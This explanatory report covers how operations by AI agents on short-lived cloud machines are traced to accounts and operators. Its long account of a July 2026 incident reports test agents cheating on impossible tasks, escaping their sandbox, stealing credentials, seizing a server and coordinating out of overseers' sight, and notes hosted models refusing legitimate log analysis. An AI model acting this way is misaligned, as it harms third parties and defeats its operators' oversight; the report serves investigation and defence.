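# Attributing and holding someone accountable for operations run by AI agents on short-lived cloud compute

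## What is disposable cloud compute, and who stands behind an agent that runs on it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Many agents do part of their work on rented computers in someone else's data centre. Such a computer may exist for only a few minutes before its owner wipes it and rents the hardware to the next customer. If an agent uses one to break into a network, run a fraud or overload a website, the people harmed will want to know whose agent it was and who is accountable for it. Finding out who was behind an operation is usually called attribution. It was hard before there were agents, and short-lived machines make some of it harder.

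In a hypothetical case, an agent rents forty machines for ten minutes each and uses them all at once to probe a hospital's website, sending requests that test for weak points. Ten minutes later, the machines no longer exist. The hospital's technicians have little more than a log showing a burst of odd requests from unfamiliar network addresses.

### Renting a computer for ten minutes

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing by the hour, minute or second. A customer opens an account, gives a means of payment, and then orders machines through a web page or from a program. No employee of the provider needs to handle the order, so an agent that has the account's credentials can place it as easily as a person can. The machines differ mainly in how much of a computer the customer gets and how long it lasts.

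A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. It runs until somebody ends it. According to *How instance termination works*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ending one erases its memory and local disk and detaches any reserved public address. The disk it started from is normally deleted too. By default, an extra disk survives if the customer added it at launch through the web console, but not if the customer added it at launch by typed command. Agents mostly work by command, so an agent that leaves the defaults alone will tend to leave less behind than a person who takes the same steps in the console. AWS wipes every block of the local disk cryptographically, according to its *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, so a later search of the physical drive should turn up nothing readable.

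A container is a lighter option that packages a program with the files it needs. It is isolated from other programs on the machine but usually shares the machine's operating system. Modal, a company that rents containers for running untrusted code, ends each one after five minutes unless the customer asks for longer, up to 24 hours, according to Modal's *Sandboxes*.

With a serverless function, the customer uploads code and the provider runs it whenever a request comes in, so the customer never deals with a machine. AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists a limit of 15 minutes for an ordinary run. The environment the code ran in can last longer. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, AWS freezes the environment, including its temporary files, and thaws it if another request arrives soon enough, but ends it within hours even when the function is in constant use.

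Companies now sell code sandboxes specifically for agents. Each sandbox is a container or small virtual machine that isolates unchecked code so that it cannot harm other customers. AWS (2026) launched a sandbox service in June for code from users or AI, with a separate environment for each user or session and a limit of eight hours. The customer uploads a program once, AWS starts it and takes a snapshot of the running machine, and each new sandbox starts from that snapshot within seconds. E2B, another provider, deletes a sandbox and everything in it after five minutes by default. Customers can choose to pause the sandbox instead, and E2B then keeps its files and memory indefinitely.

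Cloud machines are short-lived largely by default. Their short life keeps customers separate and saves money, because billing stops when the machine does. The hospital's forty visitors could have disappeared without anyone trying to hide anything.

Forty sandboxes is also well below the standard AWS limit, which is 200 sandboxes with 2 GB of memory each in most regions. AWS allows five launches a second, so launching all forty would take about eight seconds. New accounts start with lower limits, which AWS raises automatically as use grows.

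### Where the agent is

Most of the agent probably did not run on those forty machines. The model usually runs on the servers of a model vendor, which hosts it and charges for each call. A separate program, the control loop, sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to fetch a web page. The loop runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. In the hospital case, the forty machines ran the tools. The loop may have run on a forty-first machine or on a laptop, and the target was a server belonging to the hospital.

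Companies divide these parts in different ways. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats it as normal for the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent) to control the loop, the instructions and the tools, and to send only the model calls to the vendor. In the arrangement described in AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic hosts both the model and the loop. When a session starts, Anthropic's system sends a message to the operator's AWS account, and a small function checks the message's signature and starts a sandbox. Code in the sandbox carries out the tool calls and posts the results back to Anthropic. The sandbox stops when the session does. The vendor therefore holds the full sequence of the agent's requests and results, but the commands run on someone else's hardware.

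An operator can also download a model and run it on hardware they control, in which case no vendor is involved and there is no vendor log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case because, they argue, even malicious operators prefer hosted models, which are easier to use and more capable. That fairly describes the incidents they cite, but it reflects the current market and could change.

### Who can see what

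Explaining what an agent did may involve up to three parties besides the operator, the model vendor and the compute provider. One is a reseller, which buys computing or model access in bulk and resells it under its own account. Another is the uninvolved owner of an intermediate host, a machine from which someone else runs the operation, typically after breaking into it. The third is the victim. The table lists what each party would normally know in the hospital case.

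| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions, the accounts, whatever results the agent reports | Each step the agent took, unless the operator keeps and reads a record |
| Model vendor | The text of every model call, with time, session and account | The machines that ran the tools, and the traffic that reached the hospital |
| Compute provider | The account, its payment details, when each machine started and stopped | What the machines were for, and normally what went on inside them |
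| Reseller | Its own customer's details and orders | What the customer did with the machines |
| Owner of an intermediate host | Traffic in and out of its own machine, if it keeps records | Who was giving the orders |
| Hospital | The requests, their times and source addresses | The vendor, the session, the accounts and the operator |

Two rows can mislead. The compute provider's "account" belongs to the reseller if there is one, so investigators need the reseller's cooperation as well. If there is an intermediate host, the provider's records lead to someone who is also a victim.

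Of the parties in the table, only an operator who keeps good records can link the harm to an account without help. Chocron and colleagues see this as the difficulty, and note that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. An agent uses the same networks and accounts and leaves much the same traces. But the hospital has evidence of the harm without knowing which account was behind it, and the vendor has account records but can't tell which of its many sessions did the harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, remained unattributed until the company and OpenAI connected their separate investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the harm to an account with a canary, a distinctive signal in content the agent will read that the vendor can then look for in its logs.

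### From a machine to an account to an operator

"Who did it?" covers several questions, and an answer to one may be no help with the next. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator (often the person at the keyboard) and to the party ultimately responsible. For operations by agents the middle step needs changing, because nobody presses the keys for each action. What investigators can hope to find in that place is a customer account. The three findings are then:

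- Machine attribution establishes which machine sent the traffic. For the hospital, this means matching each source address and time to a particular rented machine.
- Account attribution establishes which customer account controlled that machine, or which account made the model calls behind it.
- Operator attribution establishes which person or organisation stood behind the account.

Identifying the machine behind an operation is often easier than people assume. The sender of a packet of data can forge the source address, but Clark and Landau point out in *Untangling Attribution* that the reply goes to that address, so anyone who wants a reply has to give a real one. An agent that probes a website needs replies, so the address in the hospital's log is probably genuine, at least as the last stop before the hospital. But a provider can give an address to a new customer once the old machine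 is gone, so an address without an exact time may point to the wrong customer.

Tracing a machine to an account can lead to the wrong person when an intruder works through an intermediate host. In Lin's worked example, traffic reaches a US military computer from a machine in Arkansas whose owner, an eighty-four-year-old woman, knows nothing about it. The intruder is in Greece, holds Chinese citizenship and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is friendly with a Russian intelligence officer. Perfect forensic work on every machine in the chain would still not settle whether to blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin regards that decision as largely legal and political.

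The step from account to operator fails in more ordinary ways, such as a stolen password, a stolen card or a front company. As He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a trace may end at a definite legal person who is not the responsible one, because someone else is using that person as a front. This risk applies to any scheme that checks identities.

Similar distinctions appear in work on conflict between states. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and treats proof of one as not by itself establishing the others. It cites the Tallinn Manual, an experts' guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, which describes an origin in government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming the government.

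How far up the chain someone needs to go depends on their goal. Clark and Landau contrast stopping a flood of traffic, which requires only the addresses of the attacking machines, with bringing the attacker to justice, which requires a person's name but can wait. Blocking addresses is less effective against disposable machines. By the time the hospital has blocked forty addresses, the machines behind them are gone, and the next forty machines may have different addresses. Someone has to reach at least the account to stop the operation for good.

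### Naming someone is not holding them to account

Investigators can identify an agent's operator and still be unable to hold it accountable, for example when it is a company in a country whose authorities ignore every request. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper on European Union institutions, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as part of the definition and holds that openness alone is not enough. Applied to agents, accountability means that an identified party must answer for an operation and that others can make that party stop the operation, repair the damage or pay.

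Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. It can exist without accountability. An operator nobody has identified may well owe the hospital damages, but the hospital has no one to sue. Practical control is also separate from both. A vendor can stop the probing by suspending the right account, even if nobody learns the operator's name.

Agents also leave more room to argue about who the actor is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which examines failures of agents in a social setting, asks whether responsibility for a harmful act lies with the agent that carried it out, the developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, or the company whose training left the model open to manipulation. The paper does not settle the question, and adds that the answer is even less clear when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

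### What is old and what agents change

Much of this would have been familiar in 2010. That year, Clark and Landau described botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that one person commands and may rent out. They also described attacks that hop through a series of compromised machines, and thieves who log in under stolen identities to lay a false trail. Rented servers and stolen accounts raise the same difficulties whether a person or a model sends the commands.

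One change is speed. CyberInsider reports a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which, according to Google's threat analysts, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to build and launch a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. There is no human team to compare this with, so the figure illustrates the change more than it measures it. But the compromised organisation was in the same position as Lin's woman in Arkansas, and six hours gave it little time to notice.

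Scale is another problem, because one operator can run many agents and one task can start many sessions. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for any single incident, since investigators can combine platform records, payment trails and legal demands until they can name someone. But they worry that incidents will arrive faster than investigators can work, because each needs its own investigation across several companies. They cite the public catalogue of software flaws, where US government staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. This is only an analogy, since cataloguing flaws is different from investigating incidents, but it is probably a sound one.

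The change with the least precedent is harm that no human intended. Chocron and colleagues call harm intentional when the operator deploys the agent to cause it, and unintentional when the operator did not seek it. The distinction depends on the operator's purpose, not the severity of the damage, and an operator who meant no harm may still be responsible for it. Their examples of unintended harm include a customer-retention agent that finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment, and a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service because someone configured it badly. Text on a web page can also redirect an agent to steal data.

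In Lin's older framework, attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have decided that an incident was foul play, so accidents mostly fall outside it. The hospital cannot tell whether its incident was foul play. The operator may have wanted patient records. Or the operator may run a website that compares waiting times and have asked an agent to collect the latest figures, and the agent began trying other ways in when the page would not load. The forty machines, the ten minutes and the lines in the hospital's log could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in the operator's instructions, which the hospital cannot see, and in how the operator behaves afterwards. The website owner has no reason to have hidden and may help once someone calls, while a thief will have prepared for an investigation.

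## What evidence does a short-lived machine leave, and how long does it last?

Deleting a rented machine usually destroys everything inside it. But the provider keeps records about the machine, such as who ordered it and its internet address, and some of those last for months. The hospital's chances of finding out who was behind the forty machines depend mainly on these records.

### Inside the machine

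A machine's memory contains its running programs, the passwords they are using and any results they have not yet saved. If the agent's control loop runs there, memory also contains the agent's instructions, which could settle whether the operator wanted patient records or waiting times. The local disk holds files the agent has downloaded or written. The contents of memory and the local disk disappear with the machine, so customers have to copy any files they want to keep elsewhere first, according to AWS's *Preserve data when an instance is terminated*. Investigators will rarely reach a machine that runs for only ten minutes in time, so they usually get only what the customer chose to save.

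The operating system logs logins, errors and programs started. These logs are normally stored on the machine's disk and disappear with it, unless the customer installs a program that sends them somewhere else. Amazon's program is called the CloudWatch agent, though it is not an AI agent. The logs it sends never expire by default, but customers can choose to keep them for between one day and ten years, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Agent adds support for Configurable Log Group Retention* (2022). Customers can get rid of evidence by shortening this period, because AWS deletes any data older than the current setting, according to its *How do I determine the cause of my deleted logs*. Google Cloud keeps application logs for 30 days unless the customer changes the period.

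### Traffic in and out

A flow record lists the two addresses in a network connection, the times and the amount of data, but not the content. Such a record could confirm that a particular machine contacted the hospital. Customers of all three big providers must turn flow records on themselves, as AWS's *Flow logs basics*, Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* and Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Flow Logs* describe. On AWS, a new flow log can take several minutes to start, so if it is created at the same time as a machine that runs for ten minutes, it may miss much of the machine's traffic. A log that already covers that part of the network records a new machine as soon as the machine sends traffic.

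Google's network traffic logs are incomplete by design. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* explains that Google samples packets, and that a connection with more packets is more likely to appear in the logs. A few small requests to a hospital might not be recorded, so an empty log does not prove that a machine sent nothing.

AWS groups traffic into windows of up to ten minutes by default, or up to one minute on machines built on its Nitro hardware. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, an outgoing record contains the machine's private address, which is valid only inside the customer's network. The hospital's log contains the machine's public address, so an investigator would do better to search for the hospital's address as the destination. AWS's default format includes the customer's account number but not the machine's identifier, which the customer must request as an extra field.

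Google Cloud keeps flow records for 30 days by default. Microsoft puts them in the customer's own storage. According to Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, those records have no expiry date if the customer set up the log from the command line, but a customer who uses the web portal has to pick a retention period. Some Azure customers still use an older type of flow log, which Microsoft will retire in September 2027. Microsoft's *Migrate from network security group flow logs to virtual network flow logs* says existing records will stay in storage for the period the customer set.

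The weakness of flow records as evidence is that they belong to the customer under investigation. A company whose price-monitoring agent went wrong may well have them, but someone who rented forty machines to steal patient data has no reason to pay for a record of it. Flow records are more likely to exist when the machine was an intermediate host, because then the account belongs to another victim.

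### Who ordered the machine

The control-plane log is the provider's record of who created, changed or deleted cloud resources. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all keep one by default, and customers can't edit it. AWS shows customers the past 90 days of events, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Microsoft deletes entries after 90 days, and no other record identifies a resource's creator, according to *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Google Cloud keeps its equivalent for 400 days, and customers can't shorten that period. These records remain available for the same length of time even if the machine existed for only ten minutes.

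AWS's default log history records the launch and deletion of a machine, but not reads of stored files or commands run inside the machine. Each search covers one account in one region, so an investigator has to search separately in each region the suspect used. Weinberg (2026) notes in *CLOUDBURST* that AWS's entries include the identity that made the call, the software it used and the address it came from. That address belongs to whatever requested the machine, so it may lead to the control loop or to the operator's laptop.

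Providers also create address-assignment and billing records, whether or not the customer wants them. They need to know which machine holds each public address to deliver traffic, and they need to measure use to charge for it. These records are probably the hospital's best hope, but the logging guides from Amazon, Microsoft and Google give no retention period for either kind. Whether the law requires providers to keep them is a separate question. The table's retention periods apply to the copies customers can read, and a provider may keep its own copies for longer.

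| Evidence | Who holds it | On by default? | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and local disk | The customer, on the provider's hardware | Yes | Until deletion | Until deletion | Until deletion |
| Operating-system logs | The customer | Only on the machine itself | No expiry once sent to AWS's log service | Depends where the customer sends them | 30 days once sent to Google's log service |
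| Flow records | The customer | No | No expiry in AWS's log service | No expiry if set up by command, otherwise the customer chooses | 30 days |
| Control-plane log | The provider, and the customer can read it | Yes | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days |
| Address assignment | The provider | Yes | Not in the logging guides | Not in the logging guides | Not in the logging guides |
| Billing and payment | The provider, and the bank or card company | Yes | Not in the logging guides | Not in the logging guides | Not in the logging guides |

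### From an address to an account

Suppose the hospital wants to trace one of the forty addresses. The usual route looks like this:

1. The hospital copies three things from its log: the source address, the exact time with its time zone, and the source port, a number that tells apart connections from the same address. It also checks how far its server's clock is off.
2. An investigator looks up the address in the public registers that list which organisation holds each block of addresses. This leads to the compute provider, but no further.
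3. The investigator asks the provider to keep the relevant records, and then seeks access to them, usually through the police or a court.
4. The provider looks up which machine had the address at that time and which account the machine belonged to.
5. The provider compares the result with its control-plane log. The machine should have started before the hospital's first odd request and ended after the last. Any flow records should include a connection to the hospital at the same moment.
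6. The account leads to a name, an email address, payment details and the address from which someone, or some program, ordered the machine.

Step 4 is harder when many machines reach the internet through a shared gateway, because they have the same public address. The provider then also needs the source port, which many websites don't log. The account in step 6 may still be stolen or belong to a reseller.

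### When the clock is wrong

Step 4 works only if the logged time is accurate. Suppose a popular address passes to a new customer every six minutes. Customer A has it from 14:00 to 14:06, B until 14:12 and C until 14:18. The hospital's log records a request at 14:09, but its clock may be up to five minutes fast or slow. The request therefore came between 14:04 and 14:14, so A, B or C could have sent it. If the logged time were 14:06:30, the true time would be between 14:01:30 and 14:11:30, and only A or B could have sent it.

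If each rental lasts six minutes, a randomly placed ten-minute window includes three customers two-thirds of the time and two customers otherwise, for an average of 1 + 10/6, or about 2.7. If the clock is accurate to within a second, the window shrinks to two seconds and includes two customers only when the request came within a second of a handover. That is two seconds in every 360, or one request in 180.

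Six minutes is an illustrative figure, and any pause between customers would make confusion less likely. But the provider's records can also be wrong. The start time in an AWS flow record may be up to 60 seconds later than the packet. If an address-assignment record had a similar delay, it would leave two possible customers about one time in six.

The hospital can correct some of this afterwards. If its technicians find that the server's clock has been consistently four minutes fast, they can subtract four minutes from every entry. Having many machines to trace also helps. With the bad clock, forty addresses produce about 107 candidate rentals. If one account rented all forty machines, it will be a candidate for every address, while an unrelated customer would probably appear once or twice. This pattern is visible only if the provider compares the lists, and an operator could avoid it by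 spreading the machines over forty accounts.

### Twelve requests from eleven addresses

An intrusion in May 2026 shows how much an investigator can lose by relying on addresses. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the intrusion, and *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes it in detail. The intruder broke into an internet-facing server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, and took two cloud credentials from it. The intruder used them to get a login key out of an AWS account, then used the key to copy an internal database.

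The requests for the key went through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code as serverless functions at many locations. Twelve requests came from eleven addresses in 22 seconds, so no address sent more than two. Many detection systems count suspicious requests per address, and Clark concludes that spreading the requests out defeated such systems.

In the next stage, eight login sessions came from six Cloudflare addresses in under two minutes, but all of them used the same key. Investigators can therefore link the sessions by grouping them by key rather than by address. The same approach should work for calls to a cloud provider, since the control-plane log records the identity behind each call as well as its address.

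The key belonged to the victim, though, so it links the sessions to each other but not to the intruder. To identify the intruder, an investigator would have to ask Cloudflare whose code sent the requests. Spreading the requests across eleven addresses may hinder the investigator less than it hindered the victim's defences, because one company holds all of them. The first break-in came from a single address in Indonesia, which could belong to the intruder's own machine, a rented one or another intermediate host. Clark does not name an operator.

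Clark argues that an agent ran the later stages. The commands included a planning remark in Chinese ("See what else we can do") and separators that would help a program split up the output but that a person typing wouldn't need. The intruder also guessed that the database had a table of credentials and asked for it, though nothing on the machine suggested what application the database served. That guess is the strongest evidence, because a script written in advance would have little reason to contain it. The rapid changes of address are weaker evidence, since an ordinary script can also send its traffic through Cloudflare. The Chinese remark is a poor guide to the operator's nationality, since a model may have written it.

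The published times are inconsistent. The text gives a gap of four minutes between the theft of the credentials and their first use, but the timeline shows 62 minutes from the start of the theft. The summary says the whole intrusion took under an hour, while the timeline shows almost 69 minutes. Neither error affects the main finding, but an investigator who asked a provider for records from the wrong hour could easily find nothing or identify the wrong customer.

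### Saving evidence before it disappears

Clark could analyse the intruder's commands because Sysdig had recorded them. Forensic readiness means preparing before an incident so that usable evidence will exist afterwards. For a short-lived machine, the most important step is to send logs elsewhere as the machine writes them. A machine that runs for ten minutes but sends its logs only once an hour may never send any.

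A snapshot, which copies the disk and sometimes also memory, preserves data that the logs leave out, but it has to be taken before the machine is deleted. Entries in Microsoft's control-plane log usually appear 3 to 20 minutes after the event, and AWS typically takes five to ten minutes to deliver flow records. An alarm that relies on either will often go off too late to capture a machine that runs for only ten minutes. Taking a snapshot whenever a machine shuts down is safer, but the customer then pays to store a copy of every machine, though almost none were misused. A compromise would be to copy only the agent's working files and its record of tool calls, which are usually much smaller than a whole disk.

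Saved evidence is of limited use if nobody can show that it is genuine. Chain of custody is the record of who collected a piece of evidence, when and how, and of everyone who has handled it since. Whoever copies a digital file normally also calculates its hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly come out different if anyone later changes the file. Storage settings can help too, as when Google Cloud customers lock a store of logs so that nobody can delete it before the logs' retention period ends.

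All of this depends on someone being willing to prepare. An honest operator has good reason to, because a full record may be the only way to show that an agent went beyond its instructions, but a thief won't. The hospital can't make up for the missing records, but it can keep its clock accurate and log source ports, which cost little and make the provider's records much easier to use.

### The Cloud Attribution Score

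Weinberg has tried to put a number on how much short-lived machines damage attribution. The setting is bait that a defender plants in a cloud account, such as a credential with no legitimate use. When a thief uses the bait, the defender receives a signal. The Cloud Attribution Score rates how much that signal helps to identify the thief:

Score = 0.35 × C × (1 − E) + 0.25 × I + 0.25 × (1 − E) × I + 0.15 × M

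All the quantities run from 0 to 1. C is the quality of the information in the signal, which falls if the thief hides behind relays. I is the share of identity information that the cloud logs capture. M is a bonus for matching evidence from more than one provider. E is the penalty for short-lived infrastructure, and it has a formula of its own:

E = 1 − e^(−δ(t + 2r + 3s))

Here t is the number of hours since the defender planted the bait, r is the number of container restarts, and s is the number of scaling events, in which the system automatically adds or removes machines. The constant δ sets the decay rate, and Weinberg's examples imply a value of about 0.05. The penalty is 0.049 after one hour with no restarts, and 0.884 after a day with five restarts and three scaling events.

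The penalty lowers the score substantially. In one of the paper's examples, a cluster of containers that restart often has C at 0.70, E at 0.65, I at 0.55 and M at 0.35. Its score is 0.324, but would be 0.57 without the penalty.

None of these numbers is based on data from real attacks. Weinberg gives no derivation for the four weights or for counting a restart as two hours and a change of size as three. The attackers and their 205 signals are simulated. The main result, that the score falls from about 0.79 to around 0.2 within 48 hours, is largely built into the formula, since E reaches 0.91 in that time even if nothing restarts. The paper reports that the fall is statistically significant, but this shows little more than that the simulation followed the formula. It also gives the average number of signals needed to reach 85 per cent confidence in an attacker's identity, always fewer than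 five, yet reports that the best setup reached only about 52 per cent. Weinberg acknowledges that the simulation is no substitute for a real deployment and plans to test the method on real signals.

The score also decays gradually, while logs stay intact until they are deleted. Suppose the hospital's provider has a complete control-plane log, so that I is 1, but the machine is long gone and E is close to 1. Without evidence from a second provider, the case gets a low score of about 0.25, even though the hospital's provider can identify the account. Weinberg partly recognises this, explaining that bait credentials hold their score best because the logs survive restarts. But those logs don't lose their value over 48 hours. AWS's default history keeps each entry intact for 90 days, then removes it.

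## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face traced to OpenAI?

In July 2026, AI agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Within days, the company had worked out in some detail what had happened, using evidence that included thousands of the intruder's own commands, but it did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company could not tell whether the agents used a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a model that anyone can download. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

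OpenAI was the operator but did not realise this until 20 July. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found a way out of the environment, and went to Hugging Face to look for material about the test. By OpenAI's account, nobody there intended any of this, so the case counts as an accident rather than a theft.

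### Rebuilding the record

The agents worked through an intermediate host in Modal's cloud that belonged to one of Modal's customers. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had put an application online that would run code from anyone on the internet without a login, and the agents never got out of the customer's container. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that Hugging Face later amended its report to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself. Modal's account records could therefore identify the customer, but the customer had done nothing worse than leave the application open to anyone.

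While Hugging Face was shutting the intruder out, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal container, which helped trace the attack. It published the results on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and Schneier quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators translated the log entries into the commands the agents had typed, then looked for matching events in Hugging Face's own logs, mainly those of the machines that process customers' datasets. They recovered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

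That averages about 160 actions an hour, but the pace was uneven. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face, compared with 1,135 the day before.

The agents had full control of the Modal container, so they could have altered any logs stored there. Hugging Face's logs were harder to tamper with, but they recorded the effects of the commands and contained little information about where the commands came from. When the two sets of logs have matching entries for the same moment, an investigator can be fairly confident that the action took place.

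The record is still incomplete because Hugging Face recovered only some of the container's logs. Even those would probably have been lost if the container had closed on Modal's default five-minute schedule, but the agents were still using it when Hugging Face stepped in.

Nobody could have analyzed the logs by hand in a reasonable time. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face explains that most of the actions had failed. The successful ones were hard to find among them, so Hugging Face gave the logs to AI models. Forlini reports that it started with Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the vendors' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone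 can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because it ran the model on its own hardware, the stolen passwords in the logs also never left the company.

This work established what the intruder had done, but it did not lead to an account that belonged to the intruder, because the agents had used other people's accounts. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and passed them to the others. The agents also used a login that had leaked onto a public text-sharing site to store stolen data in an account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

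### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had its own evidence, some of it two months old. Its agents could install software only from an internal server that ran Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. In May, agents found that they could leave notes for each other on this server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around that time. Agents had already visited Hugging Face, using login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these visits to the July attack.

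On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it went down, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI replaced the server, fixed the flaw and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The company believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 8 July the agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

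Two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff already knew that agents in this test were attacking the systems around them. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and it concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

The gap appeared again after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Hugging Face had just described an autonomous agent, apparently built on software for security research, that had been active over the previous weekend. OpenAI had been running thousands of agents on a security test that same weekend. The resemblance is clear in hindsight, but whoever wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the June alert.

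The published accounts disagree about these dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and lists the customer enquiry under 16 July. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI made no contact until 20 July. OpenAI's technical report, the most detailed source, dates the customer enquiry to 17 July and a second approach to 20 July. This would explain Fortune's version if Reuters's sources counted only the second approach.

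### The match

The discovery began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI saw no connection between the two incidents. Staff began to shut down the ExploitGym runs a little over five and a half hours after the alert.

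Working backwards, the investigators then found that an earlier run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. They used the file to find the account, and preserved the account's contents before removing them from public view. The contents included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. The two companies compared their evidence and found two more matches.

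| Evidence | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation | Could it be a coincidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Among the files from the Organization 1 account | Two already replaced as stolen | Yes, if they had leaked publicly and a second thief had found them |
| Artifactory hostname | The name of OpenAI's own internal server | Appeared in the evidence | Hardly, unless someone planted it |
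| Organization 1 account | The agents' storage area | Appeared in the evidence | Possibly, since the account's login had leaked |

The credentials prompted the companies to talk, but they may be the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. OpenAI does not say which two credentials Hugging Face had replaced, and some of those the agents used had been on the open internet. The hostname is stronger evidence because an outsider would have little reason to know it. An intruder could have planted it to frame OpenAI, but would also have had to get the same credentials into an account that OpenAI's agents were using. Together, the three pieces of evidence left little doubt that the attack came from OpenAI's agents.

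OpenAI's records later provided further evidence of the connection. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and transcripts from OpenAI's agents show that some of them found their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI by itself. It had the hostname by 20 July, but OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there had recognised it. Another possible lead came on 10 July, when Hugging Face's systems turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was also a customer, so traffic from its servers was normal. An investigator would have needed a reason to pick out those requests, and there seems to have been none until 20 July.

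### One agent or seven hundred?

Hugging Face's July timeline refers throughout to "the agent", but three outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to examine its records found that hundreds of agents took part. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running with some of its safeguards off.

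To Hugging Face, 700 agents using the same container, stolen logins and tools would look much like one. The 17,600 actions it counted average about 25 per attacking agent, and some agents ran for days, which suggests that much of their activity was not visible to Hugging Face.

Even OpenAI had difficulty working out which agent did what. Until early July, many of its test environments used a single shared login for Artifactory, so a log that recorded only the login did not show which agent had acted. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs after the outage, but this did not give each agent a separate identity. According to Willison, the agents wrote on the next message board through a part of the server that required no login.

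The agents chose names for themselves, mostly based on their tasks, but nothing stopped one agent from posting under another's name. After some impersonations, they worked out a way to sign their messages cryptographically. The names also confused the investigators. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

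To get around this, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their source by searching the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the results, they estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Hugging Face had used the same tracing technique with the Modal logs.
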